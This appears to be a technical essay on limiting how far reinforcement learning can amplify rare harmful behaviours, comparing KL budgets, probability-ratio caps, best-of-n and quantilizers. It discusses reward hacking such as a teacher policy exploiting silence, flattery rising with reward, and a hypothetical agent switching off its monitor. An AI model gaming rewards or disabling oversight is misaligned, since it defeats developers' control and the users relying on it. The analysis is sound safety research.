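Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations in a training set would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the trained policy is more than 10 nats from real teachers, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral. If so, Mixtral overestimates how often real teachers stay silent, and training has exploited that error.

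The comparison is correct for near-certain behaviour, since a policy can guarantee an event within 10 nats only if the event's reference probability is at least one in 22,000. But the 10-nat policy had only moderate success at staying silent, and the two-outcome formula gives very different answers for behaviour that is less than certain:

| How often the policy shows the behaviour | Lowest reference probability that 10 nats allow |
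|---|---|
| Always | 1 in 22,000 |
| 90% of the time | 1 in 96,000 |
| Half the time | 1 in 1.9 billion |

Suppose the policy stays silent in half of its conversations and real teachers stay silent in one in 22,000. The formula then gives a minimum divergence from the real teachers of only 4.3 nats. To show that the divergence exceeds 10 nats, we would have to believe that real teachers stay silent in fewer than one in 1.9 billion conversations, which is much harder to judge by intuition.

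The 20-nat policy came closer to constant silence, but the corresponding threshold is e⁻²⁰, or about one in 485 million, which is also hard to compare with real classrooms. Cohen and colleagues may well be right that Mixtral exaggerates how often teachers say nothing, but their rough comparison doesn't establish it. Measuring the probability of silence under Mixtral and in its training data would be more convincing.

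### The cost of finding a rare event

Training needs about 1/p attempts to produce one example of an event with probability p, as rejection sampling does. A one-in-a-billion event therefore takes about a billion replies to find, even if making it near-certain requires only a small KL divergence.

Even very large training runs fall well short of this. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems, sampling 16 replies per question in batches of up to 512. If 512 counts questions, the first 3,600 steps produced at most about 29 million replies, with a 3% chance of including a one-in-a-billion reply. The KL penalty was too weak to matter much because β was only 0.0001 and the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps.

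A single example is probably not enough either. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text game to measure how many successes training needs. The player must open obstacles such as a locked chest. A key normally works 80% of the time, but a few chests have a changed lock that only another tool, such as a hammer, will open. When the key fails, the player can't tell whether the lock has changed. If 5% of locks have changed, the best strategy is to try the key twice and switch to the hammer if both attempts fail.

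The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games, so they could control how often the models had seen a timely switch. They then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, usually for 102,400 attempts. When the switch appeared in 1 in 23 relevant decisions in the games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in 1 in 232 or less often.

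Making a one-in-232 choice certain takes only 5.4 nats, and the standard runs had no KL penalty, so the divergence required was not the obstacle. Training made the switch even rarer, cutting its probability by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works, while successes with the hammer were rare. This is mildly reassuring for safety, although halving a behaviour's probability adds only 0.7 nats to the divergence needed to make it certain.

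The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. One run in ten learned to switch when about 10 such groups were expected, compared with half of runs at 35 and nine in ten at 80.

This also explains why some ways of using the same number of attempts worked better. Only 1 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 256 attempts, compared with 9 of 10 with groups of 4, because a second success in the same group adds little. All 10 runs succeeded when the 400 problems from the large-group runs were each shown eight times instead of once.

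Rarity delayed learning but did not prevent it. With four to eight times the usual number of attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the one-in-232 switch, almost exactly as predicted from the count. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the usual number of attempts for an even chance of being learned. A strong KL penalty raised the number of successful groups needed by about half, so it slowed discovery without ruling it out.

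If a one-in-a-billion behaviour also needed 35 successful groups, training would have to sample about 35 billion attempts. The researchers caution that the figure of 35 is specific to their game and training method, and their largest model had only 85 million parameters. But if the required number of successes is fixed, the number of attempts needed is proportional to 1/p.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in ordinary language models. They rewarded several models only for producing one particular film quotation:

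| Model | Quotation before training | Quotation after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The last model never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before or after training. It probably gave the quotation a nonzero chance, so a modest KL budget might have permitted a policy that always wrote it, but training had no successful example to learn from.

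Once a behaviour appears often enough, training can amplify it greatly. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study strategies, defined as groups of solutions that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. They prove, under some assumptions about the training settings, that GRPO and similar methods concentrate almost all probability on one strategy. A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent this if the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β, much as the exponential formula implies. But that result describes the best policy, and training still has to find the strategy before it can strengthen it.

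### Which tokens training promotes

Measurements of individual tokens also suggest that training rarely makes very unlikely choices common. *Sparse but Critical* examined the positions where a model trained on mathematics differed noticeably from the original. At each position, the Qwen team checked how probable the trained model's most likely token had been under the original model. That probability was below 1% for only about 5% of these tokens with DAPO training, and for almost none with SimpleRL training.

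Most changes reordered options that were already plausible. At the same positions, the trained model's first choice was already among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. At about 30% of positions, that choice already ranked first, and training changed only its probability.

The training method affects how often unlikely tokens become more likely. DAPO limits how much each update can raise a token's probability, and a smaller model trained with a looser limit promoted unlikely tokens more often than one trained with a tighter limit. Even the tighter limit allows large increases over many rounds, because it is measured against a recent copy of the model and resets when that copy is replaced. A token whose probability rose 20% each round would go from one in a billion to near-certainty in about 114 rounds, or about 84 rounds at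 28%.

These results are evidence against sudden jumps at a single token, at least in mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence about whole behaviours. Nine tokens that each start at one in ten form a one-in-a-billion sequence, and training could make that sequence certain without promoting any token that started below 1%. The original model could also already solve about 8% of the competition problems in the main test, so there was little need for training to promote very unlikely tokens. The Qwen team adds that the few large promotions may still matter for the improvement in reasoning.

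### Reaching a rare behaviour in steps

Suppose a behaviour consists of nine successive choices, each with a one-in-ten probability given the earlier ones, and each choice is rewarded separately. Training can make the first choice common, then find the second among replies that already contain the first, and so on. The table compares this with rewarding only the complete behaviour, using the text game's threshold of 35 successes as a rough guide.

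| | Reward only for the complete behaviour | Reward for each of nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence for certainty | 20.7 nats | 9 × 2.3 = 20.7 nats |
| Expected attempts to see each rewarded success once | 1 billion | 9 × 10 = 90 |
| Attempts for 35 of each | 35 billion | 9 × 350 = 3,150 |

The chain rule makes the total divergence the same in both columns, so a KL budget restricts the easier and harder searches equally. A one-in-ten choice has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 29 attempts, so each step needs only tens of samples to get started. Training can also work without rewarding every step. If a reward came only after every third choice, training would face three one-in-a-thousand searches, with an expected total of about 3,000 attempts.

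Clay and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that partial rewards help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, which the model initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only correct final answers raised this to 10.2%. Giving partial credit for reaching any of five key parts of the solution, as judged by another language model, raised it to 92.2%. In the quotation task, rewarding letter-by-letter closeness to the target text raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 0.48% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward.

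The paper concludes that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support in the base model", but the behaviours in its successful examples were not that rare. They started at rates of 0.48% and 3.9%, which correspond to 5.3 and 3.2 nats. The researchers also first taught one version of the mathematics model to avoid the correct answer, after which its success rate was 0% in 128 samples. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it learned some of the intermediate steps, but it still never gave the right answer. This supports the stepwise route for the early steps but not for the last one.

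Cohen and colleagues' teacher probably also became silent step by step. If each of the 6 million timesteps in training was one token, each policy went through only about 23,000 episodes. That is far too few to produce a fully silent conversation by chance if such conversations were anywhere near as rare as 20 nats would allow. But the policy received a reward after every student reply, so a single empty exchange could earn a reward and become more common before a fully silent episode had occurred.

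Kwa and colleagues' Pythia model, which ended up writing mostly the word "the", is a stronger example of gradual change. Pages of "the" would be extremely unlikely under the original model, but each small increase in the word's frequency raised the reward.

Searches that involve no training also benefit from intermediate signals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures by sampling partial replies and repeatedly shifting effort towards those most likely to lead to the failure, as judged from the model's internal activations. This works better than sampling complete replies at random. A reward for partial progress could guide training towards a rare behaviour in a similar way.

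Whether training finds a dangerous behaviour therefore depends largely on whether the steps towards it earn reward. An agent may earn no reward for finding its monitoring software or opening the settings, only for switching the monitor off. By contrast, a chatbot may score slightly higher with each increase in flattery. When the intermediate steps earn reward, developers also have a better chance of noticing the problem, because milder versions of the behaviour become common before the extreme version does.

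### Generalisation and planning

Training can also make a behaviour more likely without sampling it, if it reinforces a related skill. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw this in a game with nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of the rules. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs and on only some in the other 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures.

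This considerably weakens the objection that training would need too many attempts to find a rare behaviour. The number needed depends on how often the general habit succeeds during training, which can be far more often than the particular act that someone fears. However, all nine rules shared one simple structure, and the models had learned them from the same artificial games, so we can't tell how readily a language model would generalise from, say, exploiting a weak software test to deceiving its developers.

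*Ring-Zero* offers some evidence from a much larger model. Tang and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at a mathematics problem was correct. This chance rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. They interpret this as the model first discovering new ways to reason and then using them more reliably. The early rise suggests that training raised the probability of some solutions from well below one in a thousand to a level that 1,024 attempts could detect. Generalisation from other problems is a plausible cause, because a problem gives no useful signal of its own when every attempt at it fails. However, they did not trace where the new solutions came from.

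They also found that algorithms that strengthen unlikely tokens more aggressively learned faster and more quickly reduced the share of problems on which every attempt failed. Those algorithms were less stable, and in a smaller model, training without a KL penalty eventually collapsed. A developer who wants a model to find rare correct solutions therefore has a reason to choose methods that also amplify other rare outputs that earn a reward.

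Deliberate planning could shorten the search further, because a model that can work out how to obtain a high reward doesn't need to find the right actions by chance. Training might only have to reinforce a fairly common tendency to pursue reward, and the model could then reason its way to a sequence of actions it had never tried. In that case, the sequence's low probability under the reference policy would be a poor guide to how hard it is to reach through training.

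The experiments described here provide very little evidence for this. Tang and colleagues observe that their model began dividing its solutions into numbered steps without being told to, and they suggest that it was planning short stretches of text in advance. They did not test this, and the model could equally have copied the habit from textbooks. Cohen and colleagues' theorem proves only that, within a certain KL budget, there exists a policy that waits for an unprecedented event and then carries out a reward-maximising plan. The silent teacher had found a repetitive pattern, which it could continue without a plan.

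## What does a cap on the probability ratio guarantee that a KL budget does not?

A ratio cap of C prevents any output from becoming more than C times as likely as under the reference policy. No event can therefore become more than C times as likely, and the policy's average harm can rise at most C-fold. With a cap of 10, a one-in-a-billion event can't become more likely than one in a hundred million, whatever the reward favours and however well training optimises for it. A KL budget gives no comparable guarantee unless it is close to zero.

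### From outputs to events

Take any event. Under the cap, new(y) ≤ C × reference(y) for every output y. Adding up both sides over the outputs in the event gives

s = Σ new(y) ≤ C × Σ reference(y) = Cp.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) use this argument in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* to limit how often a model reproduces a copyrighted work. Their reference model is trained without that work, so it would copy the work only by accident. If such accidents are rare enough, a model within the cap will also rarely copy the work.

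A cap on the probability ratio limits a behaviour's total probability, however many outputs show that behaviour. If a model could reveal a password in a million wordings with a total probability of one in a billion, a cap of 10 keeps the total at or below one in a hundred million. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the largest ratio over all events equals the largest ratio over single outputs, so capping every output is the same as capping every event.

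A policy can reach the bound if Cp is at most 1. It does so by multiplying the probability of each output in the event by C and the probability of every other output by (1 − Cp)/(1 − p).

The same sum works for harm. Give each output a harm h(y) that is zero or more. Then

Σ new(y) h(y) ≤ C × Σ reference(y) h(y).

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) choose a cap using records of how a trusted policy behaved. They start from a closely related identity: the average harm under a new policy equals the average, under the reference policy, of harm times the probability ratio. Because their method accounts for the harm observed in the records, it can permit a larger cap than the C-fold bound alone would justify. However, it controls risk averaged over situations, and they caution that this is less informative about a particular action in a particular situation.

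This bound requires that harm never be negative. Suppose a trading agent gains or loses a dollar with equal probability. Its average net loss is zero, so the bound, C times that average, is also zero, yet a cap of 2 allows the agent to lose every time. If harm counts only the losses, the average is 50 cents, and a cap of 2 allows it to reach one dollar.

If h(y) is the probability that output y leads to some event in the world, such as a customer losing money, then that event can also become at most C times as likely.

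This guarantee holds even if developers can't list or recognise the harmful outputs, but they need a reference policy that seldom causes harm. If the reference policy leaks a password in 1% of replies, a cap of 100 allows the new policy to leak one in every reply.

For the service that sends a million replies a day and leaks about once in a thousand days, capping the probability ratio at 2.72 (1 nat) allows about one leak a year, whereas a KL budget of 1 nat allows about 59,000 a day.

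The contrast is even larger when damage is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that a policy can then cause any chosen amount of expected damage with almost no KL divergence. A cap on the probability ratio limits expected damage however heavy the tail, provided the reference policy's expected damage is finite. In the Pareto example, three policies each raised the average from 2 to 22. Across the three, KL divergence fell from 0.082 to 0.000017 nats while the largest probability ratio grew from ten thousand to a hundred million. A cap of 10 forbids all three and limits the average to about 6.3, which a policy reaches by drawing only from the worst tenth of outputs.

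### Equal limits in nats

A cap of C on the probability ratio limits the max-divergence to ln C nats, so we can compare the cap with a KL budget of ln C nats. The table shows this comparison for a one-in-a-billion event.

| Limit (nats) | Ratio cap C | Highest probability under the KL budget | Highest probability under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.68% | 1.1 in a billion |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.9% | 2.7 in a billion |
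| 5 | 148 | 27% | 148 in a billion |
| 10 | 22,000 | 52% | 0.0022% |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 75% | 0.33% |
| 20 | 485 million | 97% | 49% |
| 20.7 | 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

At 1 nat, the KL budget permits a probability about 22 million times higher than the cap does. At 20 nats it permits a probability twice as high, and at 20.7 nats the two limits are equal.

The two limits are equal because the reference policy conditioned on the event has the same log ratio for every output it can produce, so its average log ratio equals its maximum. Van Erven and Harremoës show that a conditioned distribution has the same Rényi divergence from the original at every order. A cap of 21 nats is therefore no safer against this event than a KL budget of 21 nats.

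*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) gives the same threshold, since its upper bound on a rare event's probability is informative only if the KL divergence is smaller than ln(1/p). Below that threshold, tightening a cap reduces the event's highest possible probability much faster than tightening a KL budget does. Each nat removed from the cap divides that probability by 2.72.

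A developer could keep a one-in-a-billion event from becoming more likely than one in a million by capping the probability ratio at 1,000, which is a log ratio of 6.9 nats. A KL budget with the same effect would be about six millionths of a nat, far too little for useful training.

Rarity also lowers the highest probability an event can reach much more under a cap. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) studies how much a classifier's error rate could rise if its data shifted within a fixed divergence. It shows that under a KL limit of K, the highest probability an event can reach approaches K/ln(1/p) as its original probability p shrinks. Under a cap, that maximum falls in proportion to p. If an event's original probability is one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, a 1-nat KL budget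 lets it reach 4.3% instead of 5.9%, while the cap's limit is a thousand times lower.

A drawback of this proportionality is that an error in p changes the bound by the same factor. If a developer believes an event has a probability of one in a billion and it is really one in a million, a 10-nat cap allows 2.2% instead of the expected 0.0022%. A 10-nat KL budget allows more in both cases, including 76% for the one-in-a-million event, so its ceiling is too high to rely on even when p is estimated correctly.

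If the probability ratio is capped at C for every reply on every prompt, a behaviour's probability on each prompt is at most C times its reference probability on that prompt. A KL budget averaged over prompts doesn't guarantee this, because a policy can use the whole budget on a few prompts.

The reference probability can still vary enormously with the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues estimate that rewording one request raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply from five in a trillion to 0.15%. A ratio cap of 1,000 would limit that chance to five in a billion for the original wording but would allow a harmful reply to become certain for the new wording.

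### A cap limits KL, but KL does not limit the ratio

Capping the probability ratio at C also limits the KL divergence to ln C, because KL is the average log ratio and an average can't exceed the largest value. Prinster and colleagues note that a cap similarly limits the other divergences in KL's family.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small probability ratio. The leakier customer-service policy had a KL divergence of only 0.0059 nats, yet its leak was a thousand times as likely as before. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes the same weakness in rare-event sampling, where the probability ratios serve as weights. Averaging their logarithms, as KL does, "dampens the influence of rare, large weights".

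For moderately rare behaviours, though, a small KL budget can be stricter than a large cap. Compare a cap of 1,000 with a KL budget of 0.5 nats:

| Reference probability | Highest probability under a cap of 1,000 | Highest probability under 0.5 nats of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 3.1% |

A developer can impose both limits, in which case the lower of the two ceilings applies to each event's probability. The KL budget limits broad changes in common behaviour, while the cap limits how much more likely rare events can become, even when they contribute little to the KL average.

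### The condition that a KL budget lacks

A KL budget would protect against rare events if the log ratio were nearly the same for all the new policy's outputs. Vyas and colleagues turn this into a lemma. Suppose that, in all but a share δ of the new policy's outputs, the log ratio differs from its average by at most a fraction ε of that average. Then a policy with a KL divergence of at most K nats satisfies, for every event,

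s ≤ exp((1 + ε)K) × p + δ.

To prove this, we split the event's outputs into typical ones, whose log ratio lies in that range, and atypical ones. Each typical output is at most exp((1 + ε)K) times as likely under the new policy as before, so together they contribute at most the first term. The atypical ones contribute at most δ, because all atypical outputs, in the event or not, have total probability at most δ under the new policy.

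The lemma gives almost the same protection as a cap when ε and δ are both tiny, but they can't both be tiny for the policies that cause concern. For example, the policy that uses 1 nat to raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 5.9% has a log ratio of 17.9 when the event happens and −0.06 otherwise, so the log ratio is never near its average of 1.

If we treat the event's outputs as atypical, δ is 5.9%. If we widen the range to include them, δ falls to zero, but ε rises to 16.9 and the first term becomes 5.9%. The lemma is correct either way, and it can't rule out the amplification because the amplification happened.

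Vyas and colleagues found such a split in a trained image generator. They added many copies of two pictures to its training data, then compared it with two models trained on separate halves of the data, each containing only one of the pictures. For each generated image, they took the larger of its two log ratios. The values formed two distinct clusters. Every image the researchers saw in the higher cluster was a copy of one of the repeated pictures, and averaging the values would have hidden these copies.

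The proof uses only the upper limit on the ratio, which also suggests a practical check. If a share δ of the new policy's replies have a log ratio above some level a, then s ≤ exp(a) × p + δ for every event. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 replies from the new policy and none has a log ratio above 2 nats. Then, with 95% confidence, δ is below about 0.03% on prompts like those in the test, and so is the new policy's probability of any event that had a one-in-a-billion chance under the old policy.

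That is about 200 times lower than the 5.9% that a KL budget of 1 nat permits, and the developer didn't have to know what the dangerous replies look like. But the additive error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the sample size, so bringing it down to one in a million would take three million replies without an exception. A cap of 2 nats would hold the event to 7.4 in a billion without any such test.

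A KL budget is the weaker condition, but it is useful because a cap can be needlessly strict. Vyas and colleagues say that a cap "might be too stringent in some applications", since it can exclude models that are arguably safe. A model violates the cap if the probability of even one harmless sentence rises too far.

### Best-of-n sampling as a cap

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-reward output of n draws from the reference policy, already obeys a ratio cap. The output it keeps can belong to an event only if at least one of the draws does, so

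s ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

This ratio cap of n holds for any reward, including one that is heavy-tailed, mistaken or designed by an attacker, because the reward only determines which of the outputs already produced by the reference policy is selected.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, give an example of how the ratio varies with the reward. An output that scores higher than a share r of reference outputs has a probability ratio of n × rⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the best output becomes 16 times as likely, but only the top 17% of outputs become more common. An output of median quality becomes about 2,000 times rarer, which the cap permits because it limits only increases in probability.

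The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, though researchers long treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Always choosing the better output gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so best-of-n can't exceed that, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n draws almost never include a duplicate, as with long replies.

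For n = 16, the bound is 1.84 nats. The table compares how much best-of-n can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event with the most that another policy could raise it using the same KL divergence.

| n | KL bound (nats) | Highest probability under best-of-n | Highest probability for any policy with that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 in a billion | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 in a billion | 10% |
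| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1 in a million | 32% |
| 65,536 | 10.09 | 0.0066% | 52% |

A policy trained by reinforcement learning and a best-of-16 policy could therefore have the same KL divergence of 1.84 nats, yet the probabilities they give the event could differ by a factor of more than six million. A plot of reward against KL would show them at the same distance from the reference.

Best-of-n is safer at a given KL because its average log ratio is close to the maximum. Its KL formula is less than one nat below ln n, the upper limit on its max-divergence. Mroueh derives bounds for the Rényi divergences between these two. For n = 16, the bounds rise only from 1.84 nats at order one to 2.11 at order two and 2.77 in the limit of infinite order. When the KL formula is nearly exact, a rare output cannot have an enormous ratio.

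Raising a one-in-a-billion event to 50% by repeated sampling would take about 693 million draws for every reply. Reinforcement learning can store such a change in the model's weights, after which each reply needs only one draw.

The cap gives little protection against behaviours that are merely uncommon. If the reference policy gives a harmful reply 1% of the time and the reward model prefers those replies, best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time. Beirami and colleagues mention that others have used best-of-n to jailbreak models effectively, which works when harmful replies are common enough to appear among the draws.

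The guarantee for best-of-n also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, even though the two methods can produce similar policies. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that best-of-n approaches the best policy under a KL budget as outputs grow longer, assuming that each token depends only on recent context and that the reward is a sum of local scores. But n must grow exponentially with length, and only the divergence per token between the two policies vanishes, not the total. At 0.05 nats per token, an output of 400 tokens would need 485 million draws. With that many draws, best-of-n itself could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 38%.

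Developers sometimes train a model to imitate best-of-n so that they don't have to draw several samples for each response. An exact imitation would keep the cap on the probability ratio, but in practice the trained model makes errors. Even if its KL divergence from the best-of-n policy is very small, a rare output can be thousands of times more likely than the cap allows.

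## When is quantilization the best policy under a ratio cap?

A quantilizer samples from the top fraction f of the reference distribution, ranked by estimated reward. It obeys a ratio cap of 1/f, and no other policy under that cap has a higher average estimated reward. By the designers' own standards, though, how good it is depends on the estimate's errors. Quantilization gives the best guarantee when the estimate may miss harms of any size but no large benefits. If it may miss large benefits too, imitating the reference policy or maximising the estimate can guarantee more.

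### A quantilizer with ten actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarises. A quantilizer ranks all outputs from the highest estimated reward to the lowest. The cutoff is the point where their reference probabilities, added from the top, reach f. Each output above the cutoff gets its reference probability divided by f, and each output below it gets zero. An output that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability.

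Suppose a customer-service agent must answer a complaint, and its estimated reward is the rating it predicts the customer will give. The table shows a quantilizer with f = 20%.

| Action | Expected rating | Reference policy | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $1,000 too much | 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Refund in full and add a voucher | 9 | 4.9% | 24.5% |
| Refund in full | 8 | 10% | 50% |
| Send a replacement | 7 | 15% | 25% |
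| Offer a free repair | 6 | 20% | 0 |
| Offer a partial refund | 5 | 20% | 0 |
| Offer only a voucher | 4 | 12% | 0 |
| Ask for proof of purchase | 3 | 10% | 0 |
| Link to the returns policy | 2 | 5% | 0 |
| Close the complaint | 1 | 3% | 0 |

The first three actions have a total reference probability of 15%, and the quantilizer makes each of them five times as likely. Only 5 of the replacement's 15 percentage points fit above the cutoff, so its probability rises to 25%. The average rating rises from 5.4 to 8.0. The expected loss from overpaying rises from $1 to $5 per complaint. A maximiser would overpay on every complaint and lose $1,000 each time.

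### Why no capped policy earns more

A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/f times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so its expected harm is at most 1/f times the reference policy's. The overpayments reach this limit exactly because the only harmful action is at the top of the list.

To prove that the quantilizer also earns the most reward, let t be the estimated reward at the cutoff and let q be any other policy under the same cap. Consider the sum over all outputs of

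[quantilizer(y) − q(y)] × [reward(y) − t].

Above the cutoff, the quantilizer gives each output the most probability the cap allows, so neither bracket is negative. Below the cutoff, it gives each output zero probability, so neither bracket is positive. At the cutoff, the second bracket is zero. So no term is negative, and neither is the sum. Each policy's probabilities add up to one, so t cancels, and the sum equals the quantilizer's average reward minus q's.

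Best-of-100, for example, satisfies the same cap of 100 as a quantilizer with f = 1%. If rewards follow a normal distribution, best-of-100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the reference mean, and the quantilizer averages 2.67.

The cap is also necessary if designers want this harm guarantee without knowing which outputs are harmful. If a policy made some output more than 1/f times as likely, and all the harm came from that output, expected harm would rise by more than a factor of 1/f. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies this argument to methods that choose one action by maximising a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human demonstrations. With a continuous range of actions, any single action has zero probability under the reference policy, so the worst-case loss is unbounded.

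### The same 4.6 nats, spent differently

A quantilizer is the reference policy conditioned on scoring in the top fraction f. That event has probability f, so the KL divergence is ln(1/f) nats. (It is smaller if an output straddles the cutoff, as the replacement does above, where the divergence is 1.33 nats instead of 1.61.)

A quantilizer with f = 1% has a divergence of 4.6 nats and can give a one-in-a-billion event a probability of at most one in ten million. Another policy with the same divergence could give that event a probability of about 25%, 2.5 million times the quantilizer's maximum. The quantilizer's log ratio is 4.6 for every output it produces, while the other policy's is 19.3 for a quarter of its outputs and −0.29 for the rest.

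### Quantilizing a language model's replies

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive the same policy from a penalty. They penalise any probability a policy gives an output beyond 1/f times the reference probability, at a rate equal to the highest possible reward. Moving probability above this cap can't add more expected reward than the penalty subtracts, so a policy gains nothing by exceeding it.

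They also give a simple way to run the policy on a language model: draw N replies from the reference model and return a random one from the best fN. With f = 1% and N = 1,000, this picks at random from the ten best replies. An event with reference probability p appears in 1,000p replies on average, and each reply has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the event's new probability is at most 100p. This cap of 100 holds however poor the reward model is. Drawing more replies approximates an exact quantilizer more closely without changing the cap, whereas in best-of-n every extra reply raises the cap.

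Sriraman and Block judge policies by win rate, the chance that a reply beats a random reference reply. According to the reward model, a quantilizer wins with probability 1 − f/2. Suppose the reward model and the true preference disagree on a share ε of random pairs of reference replies. Selecting under the cap can raise that disagreement to at most ε/f, so the true win rate is at least

1 − f/2 − ε/f.

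If they disagree on one pair in a thousand, f = 1% guarantees a win rate of 89.5%, and the best choice, f = 4.5%, guarantees 95.5%. If they disagree on one pair in ten, the best choice, f = 45%, guarantees only 55%, barely better than the reference model. The true win rate could be much higher, since the bound is for the worst case, in which selection favours the reward model's mistakes as much as the cap permits. But win rate is a poor measure of severe harm, because a reply that leaks a password counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly dull reply.

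### What the reward leaves out

Carey splits true performance into the estimated reward and a hidden part that the designers failed to specify. The designers know only that the hidden part averages no worse than −k under the reference policy. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will still usually get it right when demonstrating the task. Carey then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case performance given this information.

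| What the hidden part may contain | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | Quantilizer | Average reward in the top f, minus k/f |
| Benefits of any size, harms up to c | Maximiser or imitator | Highest reward minus c, or reference average minus k, whichever is larger |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Imitator | Reference average minus k |

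Quantilization loses its advantage in the second row because the hidden benefits may lie in the actions it discards. Those benefits could keep the reference policy's average at −k even if every action the quantilizer keeps does the maximum harm, c. A maximiser risks the same harm and gets more reward. In the complaints example, the highest rating is 10 and the reference average is 5.4. With k = 1 and c = 3, a maximiser guarantees 7 and an imitator 4.4. With c = 8, the maximiser guarantees only 2, so imitation is better.

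If harms have no limit either, the actions the quantilizer keeps could be arbitrarily bad while hidden benefits in the actions it discards balance them, so only exact imitation guarantees anything.

The first row seems the most natural model for most of the harms that worry safety researchers. A reply that leaks a password or an action that deletes a database can be far worse than its reward suggests, and it is hard to think of ordinary replies that are far better than their reward suggests. The theorem also assumes that designers don't know where the harm is. If they do know, they can do better than quantilizing. In the complaints example, a rule against paying more than the purchase price would remove the whole $5 loss.

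### How much harm the reference policy may do

Even in the first row, the guarantee is only useful if k/f is tolerable. It may not be tolerable even when the harmful event is rare, because expected harm also depends on how large the harm is. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage has an expected cost of $1,000, and a quantilizer with f = 1% could raise that to $100,000 per action.

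The best f therefore depends on how harmful the reference policy is. The table assumes normally distributed rewards and gives all values in standard deviations of reward, with the reference policy's average reward set to zero.

| Reference policy's expected harm, k | Best f | Guarantee at the best f | Guarantee at f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | −0.90 | −97 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.90 | −7.3 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.94 | 1.67 |
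| 0.001 | 0.33% | 2.72 | 2.57 |

When the reference policy does substantial harm, the best quantilizer nearly imitates it. The quantilizer can select strongly only if the reference policy is very safe. Designers seldom know k well enough to read f off such a table.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal of quantilization with a heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely fine, even though nobody has inspected the apples. If the heap holds a thousand apples and we choose at random from the shiniest ten, the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 10%, whereas it could be 100% if we always take the shiniest.

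The essay also warns that f is risky to adjust, because lowering it seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the complaints example, a developer who watched only the ratings would see steady progress as f fell. Lowering f from 20% to 5% raises the average rating from 8.0 to 9.0 and the expected loss from $5 to $20. Lowering it again to 1% adds less than 0.1 to the rating but raises the loss to $100, and at 0.1% the agent overpays every customer.

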